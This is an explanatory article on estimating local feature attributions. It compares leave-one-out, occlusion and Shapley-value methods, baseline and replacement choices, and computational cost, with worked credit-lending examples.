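# Estimating which features drove a prediction: the accuracy and cost of simple perturbation methods, and when a cheap estimate is enough

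## What a local importance score measures and why it is expensive

A local importance score measures how much one input to a machine-learning model contributed to one prediction. Here, a model is any program that takes in a list of values, called features, and returns a number, called the prediction. A bank's lending model might take in an applicant's income, card balances, missed payments and length of credit history, and return a risk of default. Suppose it returns 30% for one applicant when the average over all applicants is 10%. Local importance scores divide this difference of 20 percentage points among the features, perhaps giving 15 to missed payments, 8 to card balances and −3 to a good income. Researchers also call these scores feature attributions.

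Global importance, by contrast, describes how much a feature matters to a model over a whole dataset. If each missed payment adds 2 points to a risk score in a linear model, the 2 is a global fact that holds for every applicant. An applicant with three missed payments gets a local score of 6 points compared with somebody who has none. Compared with the average applicant, who has 0.5 missed payments, the local score is 2 × (3 − 0.5) = 5. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that multiplying a coefficient by a feature's value implicitly compares that value with zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, find some such reference point in every method whose scores add up to a total.

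US law requires lenders to produce something close to these scores. A lender must give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. Official guidance discourages listing more than four or five, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide from the US research organisation FinRegLab. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the position in its *Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty also covers lenders who use complex algorithms. A lender using a traditional scorecard can read the reasons off the coefficients, but machine-learning models may use dozens to thousands of variables and combine them in ways that make the effect of any one hard to isolate. Some lenders first tried fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's predictions and explaining the simple one, but according to FinRegLab it is now widely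 accepted that such stand-ins are not accurate enough for notices to applicants.

### Present and absent features

To measure what a feature contributed, a method needs the prediction the model would have made without it. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the method fills the gap with a baseline. The baseline can be a fixed value, such as zero or the feature's average, or it can come from a background sample, which is a set of real data rows. With a background sample, the method runs the model once for each row, taking the missing values from that row, and averages the outputs. The choice of baseline can change the scores a great deal.

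A coalition is a subset of the features that keep their real values while all the others take baseline values. The term comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players divide what they earn together. The value function v(S) is the model's output, or average output, when only the features in coalition S keep their real values. For the loan applicant above, v(all) is the ordinary prediction of 30%, and the value of the empty coalition, where every feature comes from other people, is 10%. The value of the coalition "missed payments" is the average prediction for made-up applicants who share this person's missed payments and take everything else from the rows of the background sample. Chen and colleagues compare the model to a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees come to work that day, so scoring the features is like deciding how much to pay each employee.

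### Three ways to get a score

Many published methods score features by simulating their removal. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 such methods and found that they differ in how they remove a feature, which output they measure, and how they turn the results into one number per feature.

The simplest method is to replace one feature i at a time, leave the others unchanged, and record the drop in output, v(all) − v(all except i). This drop is the leave-one-out score, and it takes only one new coalition per feature. The score ignores how features act together, as Covert and colleagues note, so a feature with a good substitute can look worthless.

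Shapley values average over many combinations instead. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff. Start with every feature at its baseline and restore the real values one by one in a random order. When feature i's turn comes, record how far the output moves. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that movement over all possible orders. Grouping together the orders in which the same features come before i gives the usual formula for d features:

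φᵢ = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), where w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight w(S) is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order of all d features. Of the d! possible orders, |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! satisfy this, because the features in S can be ordered in |S|! ways and the features after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways.

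The formula is appealing largely because of a uniqueness theorem, which shows that no other rule has all four of the following properties. Shapley values add up to v(all) minus v of the empty coalition. Two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score. A feature that never makes a difference gets zero. If two value functions are added together, so are their scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on this theorem and called Shapley values for model predictions SHAP, the name most practitioners now use.

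Gradient methods don't require removing features. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. In a neural network, one backward pass (a calculation that runs from the output back to the inputs) gives the gradients for all features at once. Sarpong and Commey describe gradient methods as the family that needs the least computation, typically one or two backward passes per prediction. A gradient can mislead, because an important feature may have a gradient near zero where the output has levelled off. Integrated Gradients, which FinRegLab says lenders with neural networks tend to use, adds up gradients at points along a straight line from the baseline to the real input.

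### Interaction terms and a four-feature example

Features often act jointly instead of each adding its own amount to the output, and these methods disagree far more often as a result. For example, when a program rates the sentiment of a text, "not" and "bad" together produce a prediction that neither word would produce alone (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023, *The Weighted Möbius Score*).

An interaction term m(T) is the part of the output that appears only when all the features in the group T are present together. The terms are defined so that the value of any coalition is the sum of the terms inside it:

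v(S) = Σ m(T), over all groups T inside S, including S itself

The values m(S) can be computed from the smallest groups up. For two features, m(12) is v(12) minus v(1) minus v(2) plus v of the empty coalition, which is what the pair produces beyond its two members' separate contributions. The signs keep alternating for larger groups, and *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) gives the general rule as m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), where the sum is again over all T inside S. Game theorists call these quantities Harsanyi dividends.

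An example with four features illustrates the terms. The output is 10 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, plus 3 if feature 3 is present, plus 4 if features 3 and 4 are both present. In a lending model, features 1 and 2 could be two records of the same default, one from a credit bureau and one from the bank's own files. Either record adds 10 points of risk, and having both adds no more. The output is 0 with no features present and 17 with all four.

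| Interaction term | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | 10 | Feature 1 alone produces the 10 |
| m2 | 10 | So does feature 2 alone |
| m12 | −10 | Together they still produce 10, not 20 |
| m3 | 3 | Feature 3 alone produces 3 |
| m34 | 4 | This part needs both features 3 and 4 |

All the other terms are zero. m12 is negative because the two features are redundant. They carry the same information, so adding their separate effects would count it twice, and m12 subtracts the excess.

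Interaction terms also give a much shorter route to the Shapley values, because the Shapley rule shares each term equally among its members: φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|, over all groups T that contain i. Feature 1 gets 10 − 10/2 = 5, and so does feature 2. Feature 3 gets 3 + 4/2 = 5, and feature 4 gets 4/2 = 2. The total is 17, as it should be. The definition by random orders agrees. Feature 1 comes before feature 2 in half of all orders and adds 10, and in the other half it comes after and adds nothing, which averages to 5. (Leave-one-out gives features 1 and 2 a score of zero each, since each covers for the other.)

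### Why exact Shapley values need every coalition

The short route works here because the rule is written out, so we can see which terms are zero. If we could only run the model, we would have to evaluate all 16 coalitions of the four features to be certain that eleven of the 16 interaction terms are zero.

Each feature is either present or absent, so d features form 2^d coalitions. The formula for a single feature i pairs each coalition without i with the same coalition plus i, and these pairs include all 2^d coalitions. Scoring one feature therefore requires as many coalition values as scoring all of them. The calculation can't safely skip a coalition, because every weight w(S) is above zero and any one value could change the answer. For this reason, *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports exact Shapley values only for datasets with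 few features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

The reference case is a model with 100 features, a background sample of 100 rows and 1 millisecond per model evaluation, meaning one forward run on one input. Computing the value of one coalition then takes 100 evaluations, or a tenth of a second. Leave-one-out scores for all 100 features take about 10,000 evaluations, or ten seconds. Exact Shapley values require evaluating 2^100 coalitions, roughly 1.3 × 10^30, which would take about 4 × 10^21 years. With the same background sample and speed, exact values would take under two minutes for 10 features, 29 hours for 20, and more than three years for 30.

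Faster hardware only slightly raises the number of features that can be handled, because every extra feature doubles the work. A machine a thousand times faster can handle about ten more. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) ran the standard enumeration program on small neural networks with 100 background rows. At 2^20 coalitions it finished in a median of 9 seconds, compared with the 29 hours above, because a graphics processor can evaluate a small network on huge batches of inputs. On anything larger, it ran out of the processor's 48 gigabytes of memory.

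Knowing the model's structure can help more. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that, under a broad assumption about the data, exact scores can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a quantity. It also proves that computing exact scores is intractable for many neural networks and for tree ensembles that predict a class, even when the features are independent.

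These hardness results concern the worst case, and exact scores may be easier to compute for a particular network. The method of Boetius and colleagues splits the coalitions into groups, such as those with feature 5 and those without it, and calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on the value function over each whole group at once. A group needs no further splitting when its limits meet. The method computed exact scores at 2^25 coalitions in about five minutes. For an image of a handwritten digit cut into 64 patches, with 2^64 coalitions, it took 34 seconds because the output was constant over large groups of coalitions. But on three tabular datasets with fewer than 60 features, it could not even produce tight limits. Exact scores are sometimes available well beyond 20 features, but users can't rely on getting them for a given model, and most estimate the scores instead.

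### The right quantity and an accurate estimate

A local importance score can fail because it measures the wrong quantity for the purpose or because its estimate of that quantity is inaccurate. Extra computation helps only with the second problem.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a case of the first kind in which every calculation is exact. For example, if a model has two features, A and B, and its output rises by 12 only when both are known, each gets a Shapley value of 6. Suppose a third feature, C, is added that is always identical to B, and the value function averages over the data rows that match the known features, so knowing C is as good as knowing B. The predictions on real data stay the same, but the exact Shapley values are now 8 for A and 2 each for B and C. Taking more samples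 cannot settle which set of scores is right, because the answer depends on whether B and C should count as one feature or two. Lenders face a similar choice of comparison group. Many SHAP programs compare an applicant with a random sample of the development data by default, and FinRegLab reports that many lenders switch to approved applicants because the notice has to explain a denial.

The accuracy, or fidelity, of a quick score is how closely it agrees with the quantity it is meant to estimate. Its error can include noise, which is random and shrinks as the number of samples grows, and bias, which remains however many samples the method takes. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a value function that accounts for the relationships between features, but their general-purpose estimator, Kernel SHAP, assumes for convenience that the features are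 independent. Kumar and colleagues observe that when features are dependent, Kernel SHAP approximates a different value function from the one in the definition. Taking more samples then reduces the noise but not this bias.

How much error is tolerable depends on how the scores are used. Scores from many predictions can be monitored for drift, a change after deployment in the data a model receives or in how its inputs relate to the right answer. FinRegLab mentions that a marked shift in the reasons a lender gives for denials can be a sign that the pool of applicants is changing. Averaging over thousands of decisions partly cancels the noise in individual scores, but not a bias they all share. Scores can also be used to explain a single alert or decision, and then averaging across decisions can't reduce the noise. If the fifth and sixth reasons for a denial have nearly equal scores, noise alone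 can swap them, and the notice may then leave out a principal reason, which US rules forbid.

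## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

The choice of replacement comes before the choice of estimator because it determines the value function v(S), and therefore the exact scores that the estimator approximates. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of replacement as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based methods.

### Fixed, background and conditional replacement

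Write f for the model, x for the input to explain and x_S for the values of the features in coalition S. A fixed baseline takes every missing value from one reference input r:

v(S) = f(x_S, the rest from r)

The scores then explain why the output for x differs from the output for r. Each coalition requires one model evaluation, so leave-one-out scores in the reference case take 101 evaluations, or about a tenth of a second. The drawback is that the scores depend on r. A feature whose value equals its baseline value always scores zero, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an "important" variable may simply be far from the chosen baseline.

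Background replacement averages over the b rows of a background sample, whatever the kept features are:

v(S) = (1/b) Σ f(x_S, the rest from row k), over rows k = 1 to b

Marginal replacement, also called interventional replacement, measures how the average output changes when we set the features in S to their values in x and let the others vary as usual. It multiplies the number of evaluations by b, which is 100 in the reference case. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, use it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

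Conditional replacement draws the missing values only from cases that match x on the kept features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where X is a random case from the data

This is the prediction you would expect if you knew only the features in S. With b draws per coalition, it needs as many evaluations as background replacement, but you must also estimate how the missing features are distributed given the kept ones for every coalition. Few datasets contain enough rows that match on several features at once, so practical methods assume a convenient distribution or use near matches. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), for example, draws the missing values from the rows closest to x on the kept features. Poor estimates of these distributions bias the scores, and taking more draws doesn't remove that bias.

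### Two correlated records

Background and conditional replacement give the same results when the features are independent. An example adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much they can differ otherwise. Feature 1 is a credit bureau's record of a default and feature 2 is the bank's own record, each 1 for a default and 0 for none. Each record is 1 for half of all people, and the two records match for 90% of people. The model returns 10 points of risk if feature 1 is 1 and 0 otherwise, and does not use feature 2. The applicant in this example has a 1 on both records, so the prediction is 10.

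| Replacement | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(both) | Shapley value of 1 | Shapley value of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: a person with no default | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fixed: a person with a default | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 5 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The last two rows differ only in v(2). Background replacement draws feature 1 from everyone, which gives a v(2) of 5. Conditional replacement draws it only from people with a default on the bank's record. Of these people, 90% also have a default on the bureau's record, so v(2) is 9.

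All these numbers are exact, so more sampling won't make them agree. The outputs across the population are 0 or 10 with equal probability, so their standard deviation is 5. Estimating feature 1's score from 100 background rows gives a standard error of 5/√100 = 0.5 points. Using 10,000 rows reduces the error to 0.05, but the estimate still converges to 5, not 3.

### Explaining the model or the data

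Janzing and colleagues think conditional replacement is wrong here because it credits a feature that the model ignores. They distinguish a fact about a person from the number entered into the model. Changing one of those numbers doesn't change the other inputs, which should therefore keep their usual distribution. They therefore think the background replacement that Kernel SHAP uses as an approximation is the right quantity, and that trying to improve on it is a mistake.

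Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue instead that the choice depends on the application. They first tested a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their averages. Following the rankings from background replacement lowered the predicted log odds of default far more than following those from conditional replacement. This result was almost guaranteed because a linear model's background score for a feature is exactly how much the output drops when that feature is set to its average. Still, the result confirms that background scores reflect how the model uses its inputs.

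The second test used a model to find the genes that affect a drug response. The data were gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, with a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than background scores did. This is useful to a researcher choosing genes for laboratory tests, who wants to know about a relevant gene even if the Lasso dropped it in favour of a near-copy.

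Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, but conditional scores still credited the index because it is correlated with features the model did use. Such scores could help an auditor detect that a lending model relies on features correlated with a prohibited characteristic. They would be misleading in a notice that has to tell an applicant what the lender's model used. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) likewise recommends background replacement for explaining the model and conditional replacement for exploring relationships in the data.

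### Unrealistic inputs

The problem with background replacement is that it combines values that rarely or never occur together. To compute v(2) above, it keeps the default on the bank's record and draws the bureau's record from everybody. Half of the resulting rows have a default on the bank's record only, a combination found in 5% of real people. With stronger correlation, the rows become impossible. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, where background replacement tests pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained nothing similar to such rows, so the model's output for them depends on how its learning algorithm extrapolates.

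Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on global importance, computed by shuffling one column of the data. They simulated ten features, of which the first five had equal effects on the outcome, and gave the first two a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, those two ranked above the other three, and often above a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. The ranking was correct when the features were independent. With linear regression it was correct in both cases, because a linear model extrapolates along a straight line and the true relationship was linear. The errors therefore came from correlation combined with a flexible model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, find extrapolation errors across all non-trivial importance measures and propose replacements that respect the correlations.

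A fixed baseline can be just as unrealistic. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly detects a brain tumour in a scan. When they blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. The errors were consistently biased towards "healthy", so averaging over more masks would not cancel them. They also grew with the share of the image removed. Leave-one-out scores, which remove one patch at a time, should therefore be less affected than Shapley values, which also use images with nearly every patch removed.

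Their remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and fits a small linear correction to its outputs, so that predictions on masked inputs better match those on the originals. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, and was competitive with retraining the model. However, the scores then describe the corrected model, which differs slightly from the one in use.

Unrealistic rows also let developers hide a model's bias. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial rows that Kernel SHAP generates, so the scores made the models look fair.

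How much all this matters depends again on the question. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, hold that a score is valid only if it rests on unmodified real data, which rules out most practical versions of SHAP. They concede that those versions serve a different aim, understanding the model over its whole input space, but think few people need that. Janzing and colleagues would say that an artificial row is a legitimate test of a program, since the program does return an output for it. Both positions are coherent. But a person who asks why a model refused a loan cares about the model on plausible applicants, and a score driven by pregnant men is of little use to them even if it is true to the model. One compromise, which *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tries, is to draw the background rows only from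 real cases near x. This makes odd combinations less likely, though it also changes the comparison from the whole population to similar cases. (Realism is not the only thing users value: in a test with analysts, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports the highest ratings for clarity for a variant that draws every missing feature independently, which is less realistic still.)

### Objections to Shapley values as importance measures

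Kumar and colleagues argue that background and conditional replacement both have problems. Conditional replacement needs a model of how all the features relate, and its scores change when an analyst adds a duplicate feature, as in the earlier example with features A, B and C. Background replacement makes the score depend partly on how the model behaves on impossible rows. For instance, if feature 3 is defined as the product of features 1 and 2, almost any replacement of feature 3 alone creates an impossible row.

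They also raise objections that would hold even if the features were independent. Suppose the output is the product of d independent features that each average zero. Every coalition except the full set then has value zero, so every feature gets the same score, f(x)/d, regardless of its own value. People also can't tell from a score what to change. Suppose the output is 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a standard normal distribution, so that the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a score of +2 for x. The positive score might suggest that raising x would increase the output, but 2 is already the maximum.

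Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of importance. Chen, Janizek and colleagues answer that having two value functions is not a critical flaw, because each makes sense in its proper setting. This answers the catch-22 fairly well, but it doesn't address the other examples, whose problems come from averaging many marginal contributions into one number. Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide the gap between a prediction and its baseline, but they don't reliably show what would happen if a feature changed.

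### Rankings when features are collinear

Correlated features cause another problem, even when the scores are exact and the replacement is agreed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once under one assumption. A ranking is faithful if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j more importance, stable if retraining the model doesn't change it, and complete if it orders every pair without ties. The assumption, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives j more importance and another that gives k more.

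The proof takes a few lines, and a computer has checked it. A complete ranking must put either j or k first, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Either order is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

The conclusion follows directly from the assumption, so what matters is how often the assumption holds. In boosted trees, each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), by the same three researchers, gives evidence that whichever correlated feature an early tree picks keeps an advantage in later trees, so a different random seed can rank a different feature first. The researchers surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%, counting a ranking as unstable when a pair of features swapped places in more than 10% of comparisons.

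The features swap order less often as their true effects move apart, but the evidence on how far apart the effects need to be is inconsistent. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, *The Attribution Impossibility* reports in one table that the order swaps 48% of the time and in another that it never does.

Under the theorem, a single deployed model with a fixed seed still has a reproducible ranking, and its scores can be exact. The theorem does not apply to rankings with ties, or to methods that report a set of possible rankings or a probability for each order. It also concerns global rankings, which order features by the average size of their SHAP values. Caraker and colleagues argue that local scores are at least as unstable on average, but their argument assumes that variation between models is roughly independent of variation between cases.

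Conditional replacement does not solve the problem in general either. In the example of the two records, it gave 3 points to the bureau's record and 2 to the bank's. If the model were retrained to use only the bank's record, it would be right about as often, but the bureau's record would get 2 points and the bank's 3. Caraker and colleagues prove a version of this result for features with equal effects and symmetric causal roles. Their experiments add little evidence for it, because they used a mode of the SHAP software that draws replacement values from background data.

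They recommend training many models independently and averaging the scores. On a breast cancer dataset, this raised the stability of the ranking across repeated runs from 0.376 to 0.925. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it suits a scientist who wants to know which variables matter. It is less suited to a lender, who has to explain the particular model that made the decision.

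### Grouping features into one unit

A simpler way to handle correlated features is to keep or replace them together. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) apply the Shapley formula to groups instead of single features. They suggest grouping features by meaning, such as all those describing a house's location, or by statistical dependence. With G groups there are 2^G coalitions, however many features the groups contain. Sorting the 100 features of the reference case into ten groups cuts the number of coalitions to 1,024, so exact group scores take under two minutes.

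Grouping also prevents some unrealistic inputs, because correlated values are replaced together. If the two default records form one group, background and conditional replacement both give it 5 points. Correlations between groups can still produce unrealistic inputs. Grouping helps with presentation too. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) points out that many correlated features can matter jointly even though none of them appears in a top-ten list.

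But the group's score measures something different, and it may not equal the sum of the members' separate scores. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent of one another. Otherwise they can differ, as in the earlier example with A, B and B's duplicate C. B and C had 4 points between them when scored separately, but as a group they score 6, which was B's score before it had a duplicate. Grouping therefore fixes the problem in that example, provided the analyst knows that B and C belong together. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for choosing groups and suggest trying several groupings.

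Pixels and words usually need to be removed in groups. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so leave-one-out scoring with a fixed baseline takes 197 evaluations by patch instead of 50,177 by pixel. Patch scores are usually more informative as well, because removing one pixel seldom changes a prediction when its neighbours look nearly the same. In text, treating "not bad" as one unit credits the phrase for its joint meaning instead of splitting that credit between two words. Grouping loses detail, however, because a patch's score can't show which edge or spot inside it mattered, and large positive and negative effects within a group can cancel to a score near zero.

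## Removing one feature at a time

Once an analyst has decided how to replace missing features, the simplest estimator removes them one at a time. With a fixed baseline, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the real input and record the output, v(all).
2. Set feature i to its baseline value, leave the other features alone, and run the model again to get v(all except i).
3. Subtract this from v(all) to get the leave-one-out score of feature i.
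4. Restore feature i and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next feature.

With d features, this takes d + 1 model evaluations. In the reference case, that is 101 evaluations, or about 0.1 seconds. With the background sample, step 2 takes 100 evaluations per feature, which raises the total to about 10,000, or ten seconds.

The background version can often be run with far fewer evaluations. Only one feature changes, so any two rows with the same value for that feature give the same output. A yes-or-no feature needs one new run, for the answer this applicant did not give, and the program can weight the two outputs by how common each answer is. If all 100 features were yes-or-no, background scores would take 101 evaluations too.

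With a fixed baseline, the scores contain no noise. Each score measures exactly how far the output would move if one feature took its baseline value and nothing else changed. Problems start when people read this change as the feature's share of the prediction.

### Origins and variants

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed scores of this type for individual predictions in 2008. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied the idea to image classifiers in 2014 and called it occlusion. Their method covers part of the image with a patch, records the change in output, and slides the patch to the next position. In 2016 Jiwei Li and colleagues erased words from the input of language-processing networks. Researchers now do the same with parts of a language model's prompt.

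Sliding patches can overlap, which gives a finer map but takes more computation. A 16 by 16 pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224 by 224 image has 27 × 27 = 729 positions, compared with 196 without overlap. Sarpong and Commey also describe a version by Zintgraf and colleagues that fills the patch with values sampled to fit the rest of the image, which is a form of conditional replacement.

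Another variant replaces the feature's value with the value from one other data row, chosen at random. It needs only d + 1 evaluations, but the score depends on the row. The earlier model returns 10 points of risk if the credit bureau has recorded a default, which it has for half of all people. For an applicant with a default, the feature's score is 10 with half the possible rows and 0 with the other half. Averaging over many rows gives the background score of 5.

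A third variant adds small random noise to a feature instead of replacing it. The resulting changes in output can be positive or negative, so they may cancel when averaged. If the output rises by 3 for each unit of a feature, noise of +1 and −1 changes it by +3 and −3, which average to zero even though the feature affects the output. *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models* (Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues, 2024) therefore squares the changes before averaging them, which prevents the cancellation but discards the direction of the effect.

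Their algorithm computes this average exactly for a collection of decision trees, in time proportional to the square of the number of tree nodes. When they gave random sampling the same computing time, its normalised error was 0.13 on the smallest models and 0.01 on larger ones. They also ranked features by the noise scores and compared this ranking with SHAP's. The noise ranking did as well or better when they randomised the top-ranked features, but SHAP's did better when they removed those features and retrained the model.

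Adding small noise to a feature measures how sensitive the output is near the current input, much as a gradient does, which can be very different from the effect of removing the feature. If a tree splits on whether the default record is above 0.5, adding noise of about 0.1 to a value of 1 will almost never change the prediction, but setting the record to 0 could change it by 10 points. Gajewski and colleagues found that their ranking differed more clearly from SHAP's when the noise was smaller.

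### The exact difference from the Shapley value

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are sums of the same interaction terms with different weights, so we can write down the difference between them. Since a coalition's value is the sum of the terms inside it, v(all) includes every term, while v(all except i) includes only the terms for groups without i. Subtracting leaves the terms that involve i:

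leave-one-out score of i = Σ m(T), over all groups T that contain i

Recall that the Shapley value divides each of these terms by the size of its group:

φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|, over all groups T that contain i

A feature thus receives all of its own term, half of each pair term and a third of each triple term, as *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) proves by counting how often each term appears in the Shapley formula. The difference is:

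leave-one-out score − φᵢ = Σ (1 − 1/|T|) m(T), over all groups T that contain i

A feature's own term adds nothing to this error, a pair term adds half its value, a triple term two-thirds, and a ten-feature term nine-tenths. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, sort many published methods by how much of the interaction terms they include. They call the leave-one-out score the full effect, the Shapley value a partial effect, and the feature's own term the pure effect.

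The four-feature example gives 10 points if feature 1 or 2 is present, 3 if feature 3 is present, and another 4 if features 3 and 4 are both present, for a total of 17 with all four features.

| Feature | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 2 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 | +2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | +2 |

Features 1 and 2, the two records of the same default, account for 10 of the 17 points, yet leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. A lender who used these scores to pick the main reasons for a denial would leave out the default. The zeros still correctly measure the effect of removing one record alone. If the credit bureau deleted its record, the applicant's risk score would not change, because the bank's own record would remain.

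Features 3 and 4 have the opposite problem. Each receives all 4 of the points they produce together, so the scores count those points twice. Both errors grow with the size of the group. If an output of 10 requires all ten features, leave-one-out gives each of them 10. If any one of the ten is enough to produce that output, it gives each of them 0. The Shapley value is 1 per feature in both cases.

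### When the two scores agree

Leave-one-out scores equal Shapley values when the value function has no interaction terms. They can also agree by chance if the errors from several interaction terms cancel. Sarpong and Commey instead describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate from a single coalition, and say it is unbiased when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside it.

An example from their own survey shows that leave-one-out scores can differ from Shapley values even when the features are independent. The model multiplies two features, both equal to 1, and the baseline is 0 for each. Each feature has a Shapley value of ½. Removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1. With a fixed baseline, the calculation doesn't use the distribution of the data, so making the features independent wouldn't change either set of scores.

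The two scores agree however strongly the features are correlated if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, as a linear model does, and removed features are replaced using a fixed baseline or background. Removing a feature then has the same effect whichever others are present.

Fumagalli and colleagues show that under conditional replacement, correlation between features creates interaction terms even for a linear model. In the earlier example of two correlated default records, where the model used only the bureau's, the conditional coalition values were 5 with neither record, 10 with the bureau's, 9 with the bank's and 10 with both. The pair's interaction term is 10 − 10 − 9 + 5 = −4. Leave-one-out gives 1 point to the bureau's record and 0 to the bank's, while the Shapley values are 3 and 2. With background replacement, the interaction term is zero and both methods give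 5 to the bureau's record and 0 to the bank's.

Fumagalli and colleagues also simulated four features, one of which had no effect on the outcome. When the correlation between features was 0.9 and they used conditional replacement, every feature had a small leave-one-out score, because the other three supplied nearly the same information. Scoring each feature by adding it alone made the irrelevant feature appear as important as the rest.

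Interaction terms are also harder to interpret with conditional replacement. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes synergy, where features produce an effect together, from redundancy, where they share information. When features are correlated, one term can contain both, and a positive part from the model can offset a negative part from the data.

### Averaging two one-sided scores

Leave-one-out measures a feature's effect when all the other features are present. We can also measure its effect when none of them are, by starting from the baseline and adding feature i alone. The change, v(i) − v(none), is the feature's own term m(i). Averaging the two measurements gives:

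two-sided average = m(i) + ½ Σ m(T), over all groups T of two or more features that contain i

This counts half of each pair term, as the Shapley value does. If no group larger than a pair interacts, the average therefore equals the Shapley value exactly. In the four-feature example:

| Feature | Added alone | Leave-one-out | Average | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
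| 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The calculation requires v(all), v(none) and two more values for each feature, or 2d + 2 values in total. In the reference case with a fixed baseline, this takes 202 evaluations, or 0.2 seconds. With the background sample, it takes about 20,000 evaluations, or 20 seconds. v(none) can be reused for every later prediction.

A formula in *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) helps explain why two measurements can be enough. It gives the Shapley value by taking the average effect of adding the feature to coalitions of each size, then averaging those results with equal weight. For feature 1, the average effects are 10 when no other feature is present, 6.67 with one, 3.33 with two and 0 with all three. Interactions between pairs always produce evenly spaced effects like these, so the average of the first and last equals the average of all of them.

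Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove a more general result. When features interact only in pairs, a method can recover exact Shapley values from v(all), v(none) and any d − 1 suitably different coalitions together with their complements (the features each coalition leaves out). Adding feature i alone and removing it alone give one such pair. *PolySHAP* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by showing that a standard Shapley estimator that samples coalitions with their complements gives the same answer as one that models every pair interaction explicitly.

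Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that a single feature order and its reverse are enough. In the four-feature example, adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives changes of 10, 0, 3 and 4. In the reverse order, the changes for features 1 to 4 are 0, 10, 7 and 0. The averages are again 5, 5, 5 and 2. The two orders take 2d evaluations with a fixed baseline.

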